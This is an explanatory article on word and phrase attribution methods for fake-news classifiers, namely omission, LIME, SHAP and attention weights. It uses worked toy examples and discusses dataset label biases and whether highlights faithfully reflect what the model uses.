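# Word and phrase importance scores for fake-news classifiers, and whether they show what the model uses

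## What a fake-news classifier does and what a word score claims

A fake-news classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a headline, a politician's statement or a whole article, and returns the probability that it is fake. To build one, researchers collect texts already labelled "fake" or "real" and fit a statistical model that predicts the labels from the words. The probability alone doesn't explain the verdict, so researchers often add an attribution method, which gives each word or phrase a number for its part in the verdict. These numbers are usually shown as coloured highlighting. The highlighted words often look suspicious to a reader, but it is harder to establish whether the model used them.

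### From words to a probability

The first step turns the text into numbers, and the simplest way to do that is to count n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words: a unigram is one word, a bigram two, a trigram three. The headline "breaking secret memo" contains three unigrams, two bigrams ("breaking secret" and "secret memo") and one trigram. A simple model holds a weight for every n-gram in its vocabulary, positive if the n-gram points to fake texts and negative if it points to real ones. It multiplies each weight w by the n-gram's value x in the text (its count, say) and adds everything up, together with a constant b:

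z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The sum z is the classifier's raw score. It can be any number, and the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%. The score is called the log-odds because solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

For example, a toy classifier might have a vocabulary of three words. "Breaking" adds 1 to the log-odds, "secret" adds 0.5 and "memo" adds nothing. If "secret" and "memo" are both present, the classifier adds 2 more. The constant b is 0.

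| Words present | Log-odds | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| memo | 0 | 0.50 |
| secret | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| breaking | 1 | 0.73 |
| breaking, memo | 1 | 0.73 |
| breaking, secret | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| secret, memo | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| breaking, secret, memo | 3.5 | 0.97 |

The extra 2 points are an interaction, the part of a phrase's effect that its words do not have separately. The table also shows why working in log-odds often helps. "Breaking" always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it adds 23 percentage points to the probability for an empty headline and only 5 for "secret memo", where the probability is already close to 100%.

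### Three kinds of model

Logistic regression is just the weighted sum above. Researchers usually feed it TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency) instead of raw counts. TF-IDF multiplies an n-gram's frequency in the text by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the n-gram. In the textbook form, the factor is ln(N/d), where N is the number of documents in the collection and d is the number that contain the n-gram. In a collection of 10,000 articles, an n-gram that occurs in ten articles gets a factor of 6.9, and one that occurs in half gets 0.7. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, trained such a model on the 30,000 most frequent unigrams, bigrams and trigrams in a news collection. Each n-gram has a single weight that anyone can inspect. The TF-IDF approach is old but hard to beat. When Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in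 *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, tuned several classifiers on the same articles, a support vector machine (another pre-neural method) on TF-IDF unigrams did better than their convolutional networks.

A convolutional network first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its embedding, which training adjusts. Small filters then slide along the text, each covering a few consecutive words at a time. A filter gives a high value where the words resemble a pattern that helped to predict the label, so it works as a loose n-gram detector. The network in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski, 2026) has 128 filters that each cover five words at a time, over articles of up to 750 words. It averages each filter's values over the article, and a last unit weights the averages, adds them and applies the logistic function. The output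 is the probability that the article is true, so a positive word score counts towards "real", and comparing highlights across papers requires checking the direction of the scores first.

Transformers such as BERT also begin with embeddings. Each layer then rebuilds every word's representation as a mixture of the representations of all the words in the text, in proportions called attention weights. After a few layers, "memo" next to "secret" has a different representation from "memo" next to "staff". To build a classifier, developers apply one layer of weights, then the logistic function, to the representation of a special marker at the start of the text. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) do this for court judgments in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*. Their model accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they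 keep the first 256 and the last 256 of a long judgment. A word that a developer cuts cannot influence the classifier's output.

Logistic regression on unigrams cannot represent the toy classifier's interaction between "secret" and "memo". With bigrams, it can put a weight on "secret memo", but only when the two words are side by side. A convolutional filter can respond to the pair anywhere within its window, and a transformer can do so at any distance within its input limit.

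### Where the labels come from

A classifier reproduces labels, so what it learns depends on how people assigned them. Datasets in this field use two quite different labeling methods.

Some fake-news datasets contain single statements that fact-checkers have judged. The standard example is LIAR. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, took 12,836 short statements from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact. They average about 18 words and date mostly from 2007 to 2016. A PolitiFact editor had rated each one on a six-step scale: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true, true. A written report with links to sources backs every rating. Wang checked a sample of the reports and agreed with the verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers who want a yes-or-no task split the scale in the middle. *A Benchmark Study of Machine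 Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts statements rated "barely true" or lower as fake and those rated "half true" or higher as true, which makes 44% of the statements fake.

Fact-checking whole articles one by one is slow, so the large article collections instead give every article its publisher's rating. *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020), for example, contains 1.12 million articles that 260 news sources published during 2019. It labels a source unreliable if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, lists the source as a conspiracy or pseudoscience site or scores its factual reporting as low or very low. Sources with high or very high scores are labelled reliable, and the rest of the rated sources are labelled mixed.

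ISOT, from a research group at the University of Victoria in Canada, is smaller and its sources are more lopsided. By Siwek and colleagues' count, it has 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones, mostly on politics and world news from 2016 and 2017. The University of Victoria describes the truthful articles as coming from "different legitimate news sites", but Siwek and colleagues trace all of them to Reuters, as does Cultural Cartography in its cleaned copy of the data, *corpus isot fake news*. The fake articles come from various sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia list as unreliable. Because every real article in ISOT is from Reuters and the fake ones are not, any feature typical of Reuters articles predicts the label as well as the truth would.

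A widely used dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing platform, takes its labels from BS Detector, a browser extension that works from a list of websites. Baselight's *Getting Real About Fake News*, a mirror of the Kaggle page, gives the dataset's size as 12,999 posts from 244 websites and reproduces the compiler's warning that the labels "do not constitute capital 't' Truth". Labels can still depend heavily on the source when the categories are finer. The University of Washington's *Fact Checking* page offers a corpus with separate labels for satire, hoaxes and propaganda, but 14,170 of its 14,985 satirical articles come from The Onion, so a model trained on it to recognize satire mostly learns to recognize The Onion.

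Inherited labels are also wrong for some articles. Torabi Asr and Taboada note that suspicious sites sometimes publish accurate information and reputable ones sometimes get things wrong. They ask whether models trained this way learn the style of deception or only the style of particular publishers. Bašić and colleagues' models lost accuracy on publishers absent from the training data, which is good reason to suspect that such models learn publishers' styles at least partly.

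### Why the classifier does not check facts

The labels on fact-checked statements do track the truth, but a correct label doesn't guarantee that the text contains the evidence for it. LIAR includes a claim by Donald Trump that American gross domestic product is never below zero. PolitiFact rated it "pants on fire" because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years. An editor finds that out from economic statistics, but a classifier that receives only the statement can use only its wording. Perhaps "never" appears more often in false statements, or "gross domestic product" in true ones. Changing the 42 in PolitiFact's correction to a 2 would make the sentence false but leave nearly all its n-grams the same.

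Results on LIAR show that wording carries some information about truthfulness, though not very much. Always guessing the most common of the six ratings gives 20.8% accuracy on Wang's test set. Using text alone, his logistic regression reached 24.7% and his convolutional network 27.0%. The best text-only result that *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists for the same task is 34.5%.

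Part of the problem is that many claims in fake-news datasets can't be judged from their text alone. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, asked eight experts to sort claims from 29 datasets by whether anyone could judge them from the text. Every expert said that at least half of the claims could not be judged without searching for evidence. Some could not be judged even with a search, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which does not identify the senator. Thibault and colleagues conclude that a benchmark full of such claims may reward the model that is best at finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the dataset but have nothing to do with whether the news is true.

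Large language models are a more complicated case because they learn many facts in training before they see any fake-news data. Thibault and colleagues asked an early-2024 version of GPT-4 for verdicts without web search. It scored 89 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on FEVER, a set of claims built around Wikipedia, but only 51 on LIAR. They caution that some of the test data may have been in the model's training data. Recalling facts is still different from checking a claim, and it doesn't help with events that happened after training. For the smaller classifiers that most attribution studies examine, it is safer to assume that the model has learned language associated with the label.

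### What a score may mean

An attribution score is a number meant to represent how much a word or phrase contributed to one of a model's predictions. "Contributed" is vague, and different methods define it differently.

Some scores measure how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. Removing "memo" from the toy headline lowers the log-odds from 3.5 to 1.5, so "memo" scores 2, even though the word has no weight of its own. This is a claim about the model's output, and anyone who can run the model can check it by running it with and without the word.

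Other methods fix a baseline, here the empty headline with log-odds of 0, and divide the difference of 3.5 points among the three words so that the scores add up exactly. "Breaking" should presumably get 1 point and "secret" at least its own 0.5. But the remaining 2 points belong to "secret" and "memo" jointly, and the classifier doesn't determine how to split them. A method needs a rule for the split, and different rules give different scores for the same model and text.

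Attention weights measure each word's share in a weighted average of word representations at some layer, which is what people have in mind when they ask where the network "looked". The shares sum to 1 and are never negative, so by themselves they cannot show whether a word pushed the verdict towards "fake" or towards "real". A word with a large share may also have little or no effect on the output, if later layers give little weight to that word's contribution.

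All of these can appear as the same red highlight, so a reader who sees "memo" in dark red can't tell from the colour which of the questions the score answers. A score can be right about one question and badly misleading about another.

### Faithful and plausible

The vocabulary for judging such highlights comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Others had used these terms before, but Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on testing the two properties separately, and recent work such as El Kacemi and colleagues' still takes the distinction from them.

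They give an invented example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, in which a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words, distrust the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result. Yet the highlights have, by design, nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. The case is extreme, but it shows that neither a reader's approval nor a reader's improved performance is evidence of faithfulness.

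A highlight can also be faithful but implausible. In Bašić and colleagues' logistic regression, the three features with the most weight were "apos", "read more" and "tass". The first is presumably left over from the code that web pages use for an apostrophe, and the last is the name of a Russian news agency. Logistic regression makes its predictions from these weights, so a highlight that follows them is faithful by construction. But no reader would accept "apos" as a reason to believe or doubt an article. The highlight is implausible because the model is bad, and a method that replaced "apos" with something more sensible would hide that defect.

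Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people should not be asked to judge faithfulness by eye, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They prefer to treat a highlight as a claim about which parts of the input matter, and to test it, for instance by erasing the words that supposedly matter most. They also point out that all such highlighting assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. The toy classifier violates this assumption when "secret" and "memo" appear together, and any network that reads words in context violates it to some extent, so one number per word can only be an approximation. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, so they want to measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

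## Scoring words by changing the text: omission, LIME and SHAP

The most direct way to score a word is to remove it and run the classifier again. Omission, LIME and SHAP all do this, so they work on any classifier that returns a probability, even one whose weights nobody can inspect. They differ in how many words they remove at a time and how they turn the new predictions into scores, so the same word can get quite different scores.

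### Omission

Omission deletes one word, keeps the rest of the text and records how far the prediction falls. If f(x) is the log-odds for the full text and f(x without i) the log-odds once word i is gone, the score of word i is

f(x) − f(x without i)

A text of 20 words needs 21 runs of the classifier, one on the full text and one with each word deleted. In the toy headline "breaking secret memo", "memo" scores 2, as before. Deleting "breaking" lowers the log-odds from 3.5 to 2.5, so it scores 1, and deleting "secret" lowers them from 3.5 to 1, so it scores 2.5.

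The three scores add up to 5.5, which is 2 more than the headline's total. The extra 2 points come from the interaction between "secret" and "memo". Deleting either word removes the whole interaction, so omission counts those 2 points twice, once for each word. Each score is still the true effect of deleting one word, but it can't be read as that word's share of the headline's total.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then applied omission to them. Their score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Dividing by the starting log-likelihood makes scores very large when the model was already confident. A fall in the correct label's probability from 99% to 50% scores 68, while a fall from 60% to 50%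 scores 0.36. "Masterpiece" averaged 104 in their most accurate network and 3.3 in their simplest one. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the better network's ability to focus on sentiment words, but greater confidence alone could produce part of the gap.

Because the score is based on the correct label, a word that misled the model gets a negative score. In the strongly positive review "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", "bonehead" scored −0.82, which means the network did better without the word. This is useful for finding errors. The fall in the log-odds of "fake" when a word is removed is better suited to explaining a verdict of "fake", and it doesn't require knowing the correct label.

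### LIME

Omission only looks at texts with a single word missing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which removes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results. For text, it works like this:

1. Count the distinct words in the text, d. Draw a random number between 1 and d, and delete that many distinct words, also chosen at random. Repeat this to get thousands of altered copies.
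2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it returns.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present. Its coefficients are the scores.

As a formula, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies z. Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for a copy, g(z) is the linear model's estimate of it, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the copy's weight, with D(x, z) its distance from the original text x and σ a width that the user can set. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short: it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Since nobody can search all sets of K words, Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K words with a rougher regression and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

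LIME became popular partly because it exposed a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had a model that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. But LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

LIME's copies are not very close to the original text, although the word "local" in its name suggests they are. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, show that the standard implementation weights a copy only by the fraction of distinct words it has lost. At the default width, a copy that has lost half of them still gets a weight of about 0.5, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. Even after this weighting, the average copy of an article with 300 distinct words lacks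 almost 90 of them. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they give an example of a word whose score changes from negative to positive as the width grows. However, they prove that LIME gives sensible scores for linear models and simple decision trees if it draws enough copies.

The toy headline shows how LIME can give a word the wrong score when the classifier isn't linear. If LIME runs on the log-odds with its default width and very many copies, "breaking" gets 0.65, "secret" 1.67 and "memo" 1.17, with a constant of −0.67. But "breaking" adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of every headline. Its score is too low because LIME's linear model has no term for the pair "secret memo". Among the copies with two words left, the pair survives only where "breaking" is missing, so the fit associates the absence of "breaking" with high log-odds. In a long text this error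 spreads over many words and matters much less. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear around the text, and they suggest reporting how well the fit matches the copies.

Another limitation of LIME for text is that it removes every occurrence of a word at once, so each altered copy of an article contains either all of them or none. Suppose an article contains both "secret memo", which raises the log-odds by 2, and "secret ballot", which lowers them by 2. Deleting "secret" everywhere leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the word scores 0 even though it matters in both places. LIME also can't score "Reuters" at the start of an article, where it marks the source, separately from "Reuters" in the middle of a sentence about the agency. Siwek and colleagues mapped LIME's word scores back onto positions in each article, so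 the highlights look as if LIME had scored each position, although it scored only each distinct word.

### Shapley values and SHAP

"Memo" adds 2 to the log-odds if "secret" is present and nothing if it isn't. Omission reports the 2 because it always leaves the rest of the text in place. The Shapley value, which dates from a 1953 paper on how to divide a team's winnings among its members, averages over the possibilities instead. Imagine adding words to an empty headline one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the log-odds rise as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all orders. Written out, it is

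φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not contain i. Such a set is called a coalition, |S| is the number of words in it, and v(S) is the log-odds when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For "memo" in the toy headline, there are four coalitions:

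| Already present | Weight | Rise when "memo" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 0 |
| breaking | 1/6 | 0 |
| secret | 1/6 | 2 |
| breaking, secret | 1/3 | 2 |

The weighted sum is 1. The same calculation gives 1 for "breaking" and 1.5 for "secret", which is its own 0.5 plus half of the interaction. The three values add up to 3.5 because the rises in any order add up to the full log-odds.

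Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley values to explain classifiers and called the method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They wanted scores with three properties. The scores plus the baseline must add up to the prediction, absent words must score zero, and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before, whichever other words are present. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties.

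They also show how close LIME is to this. If LIME drops the penalty Ω and gives a copy with k of its d words left the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d, then its linear fit produces Shapley values exactly. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, which forces the linear model to be right at both ends. LIME's own weights come from a rule of thumb and carry no such guarantee. The reweighted version is called Kernel SHAP.

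The uniqueness result applies only after someone has chosen v, which makes it less decisive. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider that choice often the most consequential in the calculation. For instance, if the toy headline's baseline is the word "secret" instead of an empty headline, the difference to explain is 3 points, of which "breaking" gets 1 and "memo" gets 2. The classifier and the headline haven't changed, and both sets of scores are correct for their baselines.

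#### Sampling and spans

Exact Shapley values need the log-odds of every coalition. Three words have 8 coalitions and 20 words have over a million. Sarpong and Commey treat 20 words as roughly the practical limit. The standard alternative is to average over randomly drawn orders. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. For "memo", whose rise is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the typical error is 0.2 with 25 orders and 0.1 with 100. Each order needs about one run of the classifier per word, so one order for a 750-word article takes around 750 runs.

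For text, the SHAP software therefore uses a grouped method by default, according to its documentation page *Partition explainer*. The method divides the text into two spans, treats them as two players and splits the credit between them by the Shapley rule. It then divides each span and its credit in the same way, down to single words. SHAP's *Exact explainer* page calls the results Owen values, which are Shapley values applied repeatedly to groups within groups, though a contributor on GitHub argues that they should be called Winter values when the hierarchy has many levels. With a balanced hierarchy, the computation needed for exact values grows with the square of the number of words rather than exponentially.

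Grouping can change the scores. The position of the first cut makes no difference on the toy headline, because two words always share a pair's effect equally. But if three words add 3 points only when all are present, ordinary Shapley values give each word 1 point. If the first cut separates the third word from the other two, the third word gets 1.5 points and the others get 0.75 each.

A more practical problem is that the software usually stops before it scores single words. It has a limit on runs, which is often smaller than the number of words, and any span it hasn't divided when it reaches that limit keeps one joint score. In SHAP's *text plot* example, which explains film reviews, one passage of 82 tokens has a single score of 1.306. A passage of 157 tokens in another review has −0.086, which could mean that nothing in it matters or that strong effects in it cancel out. When the software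 summarises scores by word, it divides a span's score equally, so each token in the first passage gets about 0.016. That number is an average and contains no information about any particular word. Siwek and colleagues allowed SHAP only 100 masked variants for articles of up to 750 tokens, so at least some of their SHAP highlights for long articles must be span scores too.

### When two words do the same job

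Suppose the fake articles in a training set come from a website whose articles contain both its name and "apos", the code fragment that appeared in the logistic regression of Bašić and colleagues. Either one alone adds 3 to the log-odds that an article is fake. Both together also add 3, because the second provides no new information.

Omitting the site's name leaves the log-odds at 3 because "apos" is still there, and omitting "apos" leaves them at 3 because the name is still there. Both traces therefore score 0, and anyone reading the highlights will conclude that the article's source played no part in the verdict, when it was the entire reason for it. This is the reverse of the problem with "secret memo", where omission counted an interaction of +2 twice and gave 5.5 instead of 3.5. Here the interaction is −3, and counting it twice gives 0 instead of 3.

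Shapley values handle this case better. In half of the orders, the site's name is added before "apos" and raises the score by 3. In the other half, it is added after "apos" and raises the score by 0. These average to 1.5, and "apos" gets the same value, so the two add up to 3. LIME also finds the traces, because many of its copies lack both. But it gives more weight to copies with few deletions, so in a long article each trace gets only about 1.1 at the default kernel width.

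Li and colleagues found redundancy in word embeddings. Their model represented each word with 50 numbers, one of which dominated the importance scores on almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the model, a different number became dominant, and removing both and retraining did not lower performance. So a high omission score shows that the trained model depends on something, but a retrained model might do just as well without it. To go beyond single deletions, they also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction. In the website example, any such set would have to include both traces.

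Redundancy is probably common in fake-news datasets that take their labels from publishers, since articles from the same publisher tend to share many features. In these datasets, an omission score of 0 is weak evidence that the model did not use a word.

### What it means to remove a word

The toy classifier has a value for every combination of words. A real one needs an actual text to read, and there are several ways to make a text without "secret":

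| Way of removing | What the classifier reads | What "secret" is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | breaking memo | a shorter headline |
| Mask token | breaking (mask) memo | a word it cannot identify |
| Padding | breaking (blank) memo | an empty position |
| Language model | breaking internal memo, breaking leaked memo, … | other words that would fit there |

Deletion puts the neighbouring words side by side, which creates the bigram "breaking memo". This bigram wasn't in the original, but a model with bigram weights will score it. Deletion can also change the values of the words that remain. The usual software rescales TF-IDF values so that their squares add up to 1, so deleting some words raises the values of the others. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the change can be drastic when many words are deleted at once, as they are in LIME.

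Replacing a removed word with a mask token keeps its place in the text. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example from the shapiq software package for Shapley values and interactions, replaces every absent word this way, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a version of LIME that inserts the token for unknown words. Models like BERT learn to fill in mask tokens during their general training, but the labelled texts used to train a BERT-based fake-news classifier normally contain none, so some of the change in its output may come from the token itself.

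When Siwek and colleagues tested their scores, they removed words by replacing them with padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. In the training data, padding appeared only around short articles, never in the middle of a sentence. The researchers warn that removing words this way can produce unnatural examples and distort the model's behaviour, especially in recurrent networks, which accumulate context word by word.

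A language model can instead generate words that fit the gap, and the score compares the original prediction with the average prediction over these replacements. This comes closest to Lundberg and Lee's starting definition, in which v(S) is the average prediction over inputs that share the words in S. They then simplify it by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the simplified definition matches the original only if this assumption holds, and words in a sentence are not independent.

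If the language model fills the gap in "breaking … memo" with "secret" half of the time and with harmless words otherwise, the average log-odds are 2.25, and "secret" scores 1.25 instead of the 2.5 it gets from deletion. If the context makes a word so predictable that the language model always restores it, the word scores 0 however much the classifier relies on it. Shapley values computed this way can also credit a word that the classifier ignores. If "memo" had no effect but always appeared with a word that did, the language model would supply the other word whenever "memo" was present, and "memo" would get part of the credit.

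Replacing words with a language model's suggestions keeps the text natural, but the scores then depend on patterns in English as well as on the classifier. Deleting or masking words measures what the classifier responds to more directly, although it tests the classifier on unnatural texts. Either choice is defensible, but scores from different removal methods are not comparable, so readers can't tell what a paper's scores mean unless it states which method it used.

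### Samples, repeated runs and cost

Omission gives the same scores every time. LIME and sampled Shapley values depend on random draws, so two runs on the same article and classifier give somewhat different results. Later evidence has mostly gone against Ribeiro and colleagues' view that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights its samples. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes the method as popular "despite documented instability across repeated runs".

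The problem should be worse for long texts, because LIME then has more coefficients to estimate. By default it uses 5,000 copies. Siwek and colleagues used about 1,000, or roughly three per coefficient for an article with 300 distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores stabilize with enough copies, but the number their theorem requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 512. This guarantee is too conservative for choosing a sample size, and it gives little assurance that the scores for long articles are stable.

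*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured the stability of explanations for classifiers that read logs of business processes, which are sequences of events. LIME was less stable on datasets with longer sequences. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a model built from decision trees, so the effect of length seems to depend heavily on the classifier. These numbers may not carry over to news articles. For text, Lai, Cai and Tan had already found in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* that different models and methods share fewer top words on longer texts, though sampling noise is only one possible reason.

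Fixing the random seed can accidentally hide LIME's instability. Siwek and colleagues fixed their seeds so that others could repeat their results, which is good practice, but another seed might put other words among the top 20. Random variation can also make LIME look less stable than it is. Some researchers edit a text slightly, run LIME again and attribute any change in the scores to the edit, although some of it would have appeared anyway. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) says that one earlier experiment of this type may have underestimated LIME's stability. One precaution is to run LIME several times on the unedited text first and report how much the scores vary.

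SHAP has the same difficulty when it evaluates the model only a few times. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) explains BERT-type sentiment classifiers using Kernel SHAP with 100 evaluations per text. Any text with more than 100 tokens therefore has more unknown scores than data points. Many sets of scores then fit the data equally well, and the software's settings determine which set the user sees.

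Taking more samples does not reduce variation that comes from training. Training the same classifier twice with different random seeds produces two models, which may agree on a label for different reasons. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which applies SHAP to test questions of up to 512 tokens, trains each model a second time on the suspicion that the seed would affect the scores. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) trains 200 classifiers that differ only in their seeds. It explains them with a method that involves no sampling and only uses texts on which the selected models agree, so any differences between the explanations must come from the models, unlike sampling noise, which is an error in measuring a single model.

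Computing time keeps the samples small. For a 750-word article, omission takes 751 runs of the classifier and LIME takes 5,000 by default. On Siwek and colleagues' convolutional network, an explanation took 0.7 seconds with LIME and 1.3 with SHAP, even though SHAP evaluated only a tenth as many variants. On their recurrent network, both methods took between 4 and 5 seconds. At that speed, explaining the ISOT test set of about 13,500 articles with SHAP would take nearly 18 hours, and doing so ten times to check whether the scores are stable would take a week.

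Larger models need more compute for every run, and adding hardware shortens the running time less than proportionally. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability* reports that going from one graphics processor to six cut the running time from 4 hours to 1.5. A large language model used as the classifier has to process the whole article again for each altered copy, and few users will run thousands of passes to explain one verdict. With fewer runs, they can get stable scores for a few long spans or noisy scores for many words. For a long article, it makes more sense to score the spans first and use the remaining runs within those that turn out to matter.

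## Scores read from inside the network: attention, convolution windows and gradients

Omission, LIME and SHAP use only the classifier's output, so they need many runs. A neural network also computes thousands of intermediate values, and anyone with access to the network can turn some of them into word scores after a single run. Researchers have mostly used attention weights, the values of convolution filters, and gradients, which are rates of change of the log-odds. Each correctly describes some step of the computation, but whether it also describes a word's effect on the verdict depends on how the rest of the network uses that step.

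### Attention weights

In a simple attention network, a recurrent network first goes over the text in both directions and produces a vector hᵢ for each word i. The vector also contains information about the words around it. An attention layer then computes

uᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(uᵢ · c) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · c)

s = Σ αᵢ hᵢ

Training sets W, b and c. The product uᵢ · c measures how relevant the word is, and the second line converts these products into positive weights αᵢ that sum to 1. The vector s is the weighted average of the word vectors and represents the whole text. The last layer multiplies s by a list of weights θ to get the log-odds, z = θ · s (omitting a constant).

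Because the last layer is linear, the log-odds are also equal to Σ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ). A word's contribution is therefore its attention weight times θ · hᵢ, the log-odds that the text would get if this word had all the attention. Suppose a network of this type gives these values for the toy headline:

| Word | Attention weight | θ · hᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| breaking | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| secret | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
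| memo | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The log-odds are 1.6, which means an 83% probability that the headline is fake. A highlight based on attention would show "memo" in the darkest red, although the word slightly lowers the score.

### Highlights in 3HAN and XFake

Singhania, Fernandez and Rao (2017), in *3HAN*, stacked three attention layers. The first weights the words within each sentence, the second weights the sentences of the body, and the third weights the words of the headline and the body as a whole. The detector reached 96.2% accuracy, or 96.8% when they first trained its lowest layer on headlines alone. Logistic regression on TF-IDF n-grams reached 92.5% on the same articles.

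Singhania and colleagues made heatmaps by multiplying each word's attention weight by the square root of its sentence's weight. They suggest that human fact-checkers start with the highlighted sentences. Their evidence is a single article, in which the sentence with the most attention (0.287) contains a claim they report to be false, that Canada levies a 12 percent penalty on immigrants' money.

The network in this example probably hadn't learned any facts about Canadian taxes, because its training labels came from whole websites, 19 fake and 9 genuine, and didn't mark individual sentences as true or false. The heatmap also can't cover all of a long article. Singhania and colleagues cut articles to 21 sentences, while the genuine ones averaged 27.6, and the sentences they cut have no weights.

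Yang, Pentyala and colleagues (2019), in *XFake*, combined three classifiers in one system, which they trained and tested on 5,104 statements from PolitiFact:

| Part | What it scores | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | attributes such as the speaker, the subject and the context | 67.1% |
| ATTN | words and phrases in the statement | 67.3% |
| PERT | eight features of the statement's style | 53.2% |

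Only ATTN highlights words. It runs convolution filters over the statement and then applies self-attention, which gives every position a set of weights over all the positions. Each position stands for one, two or three words, depending on the width of the filter, so the weights give unigram, bigram and trigram views. This is a neat way to score phrases without adding up word scores. However, self-attention produces a whole table of weights, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how they reduced it to one shade per word or phrase. In their example, the system gives a statement a 76% probability of being fake and highlights "invited" and "Russia".

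MIMIC trains 80 decision trees to imitate a neural network and takes the importance of each attribute from the trees. PERT, the part that uses perturbation, replaces one feature at a time with random noise from the same distribution and measures how much the prediction changes. It doesn't perturb words. Its eight features are the shares of adjectives, nouns, verbs and proper nouns, a sentiment score, the length, whether the statement contains a question mark, and whether it contains an exclamation mark.

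Half of the statements were fake, so guessing would give 50%. PERT's 53.2% on 510 validation statements is within the range that guessing could produce. Yang and colleagues still weighted the three parts in proportion to their accuracy, which gave PERT 0.28 of the final score and the other two parts 0.36 each. A user who learns that a statement's noun ratio made it look fake may be getting a correct account of a classifier that does little better than guessing.

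Yang and colleagues also ran a study with 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who checked statements and tried to guess the system's predictions. Explanations helped people understand and predict the system but slowed them down. They give no figures for either effect, and they report no test of whether the highlighted words influenced ATTN's output.

### The dispute over attention

In 2019, several groups ran the kind of test that these detectors lacked. They changed different parts of the network, which explains much of their disagreement.

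Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test the first claim, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by the effect of removing each word, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On news articles about business or world affairs, the correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.36 for one class and 0.42 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.76.

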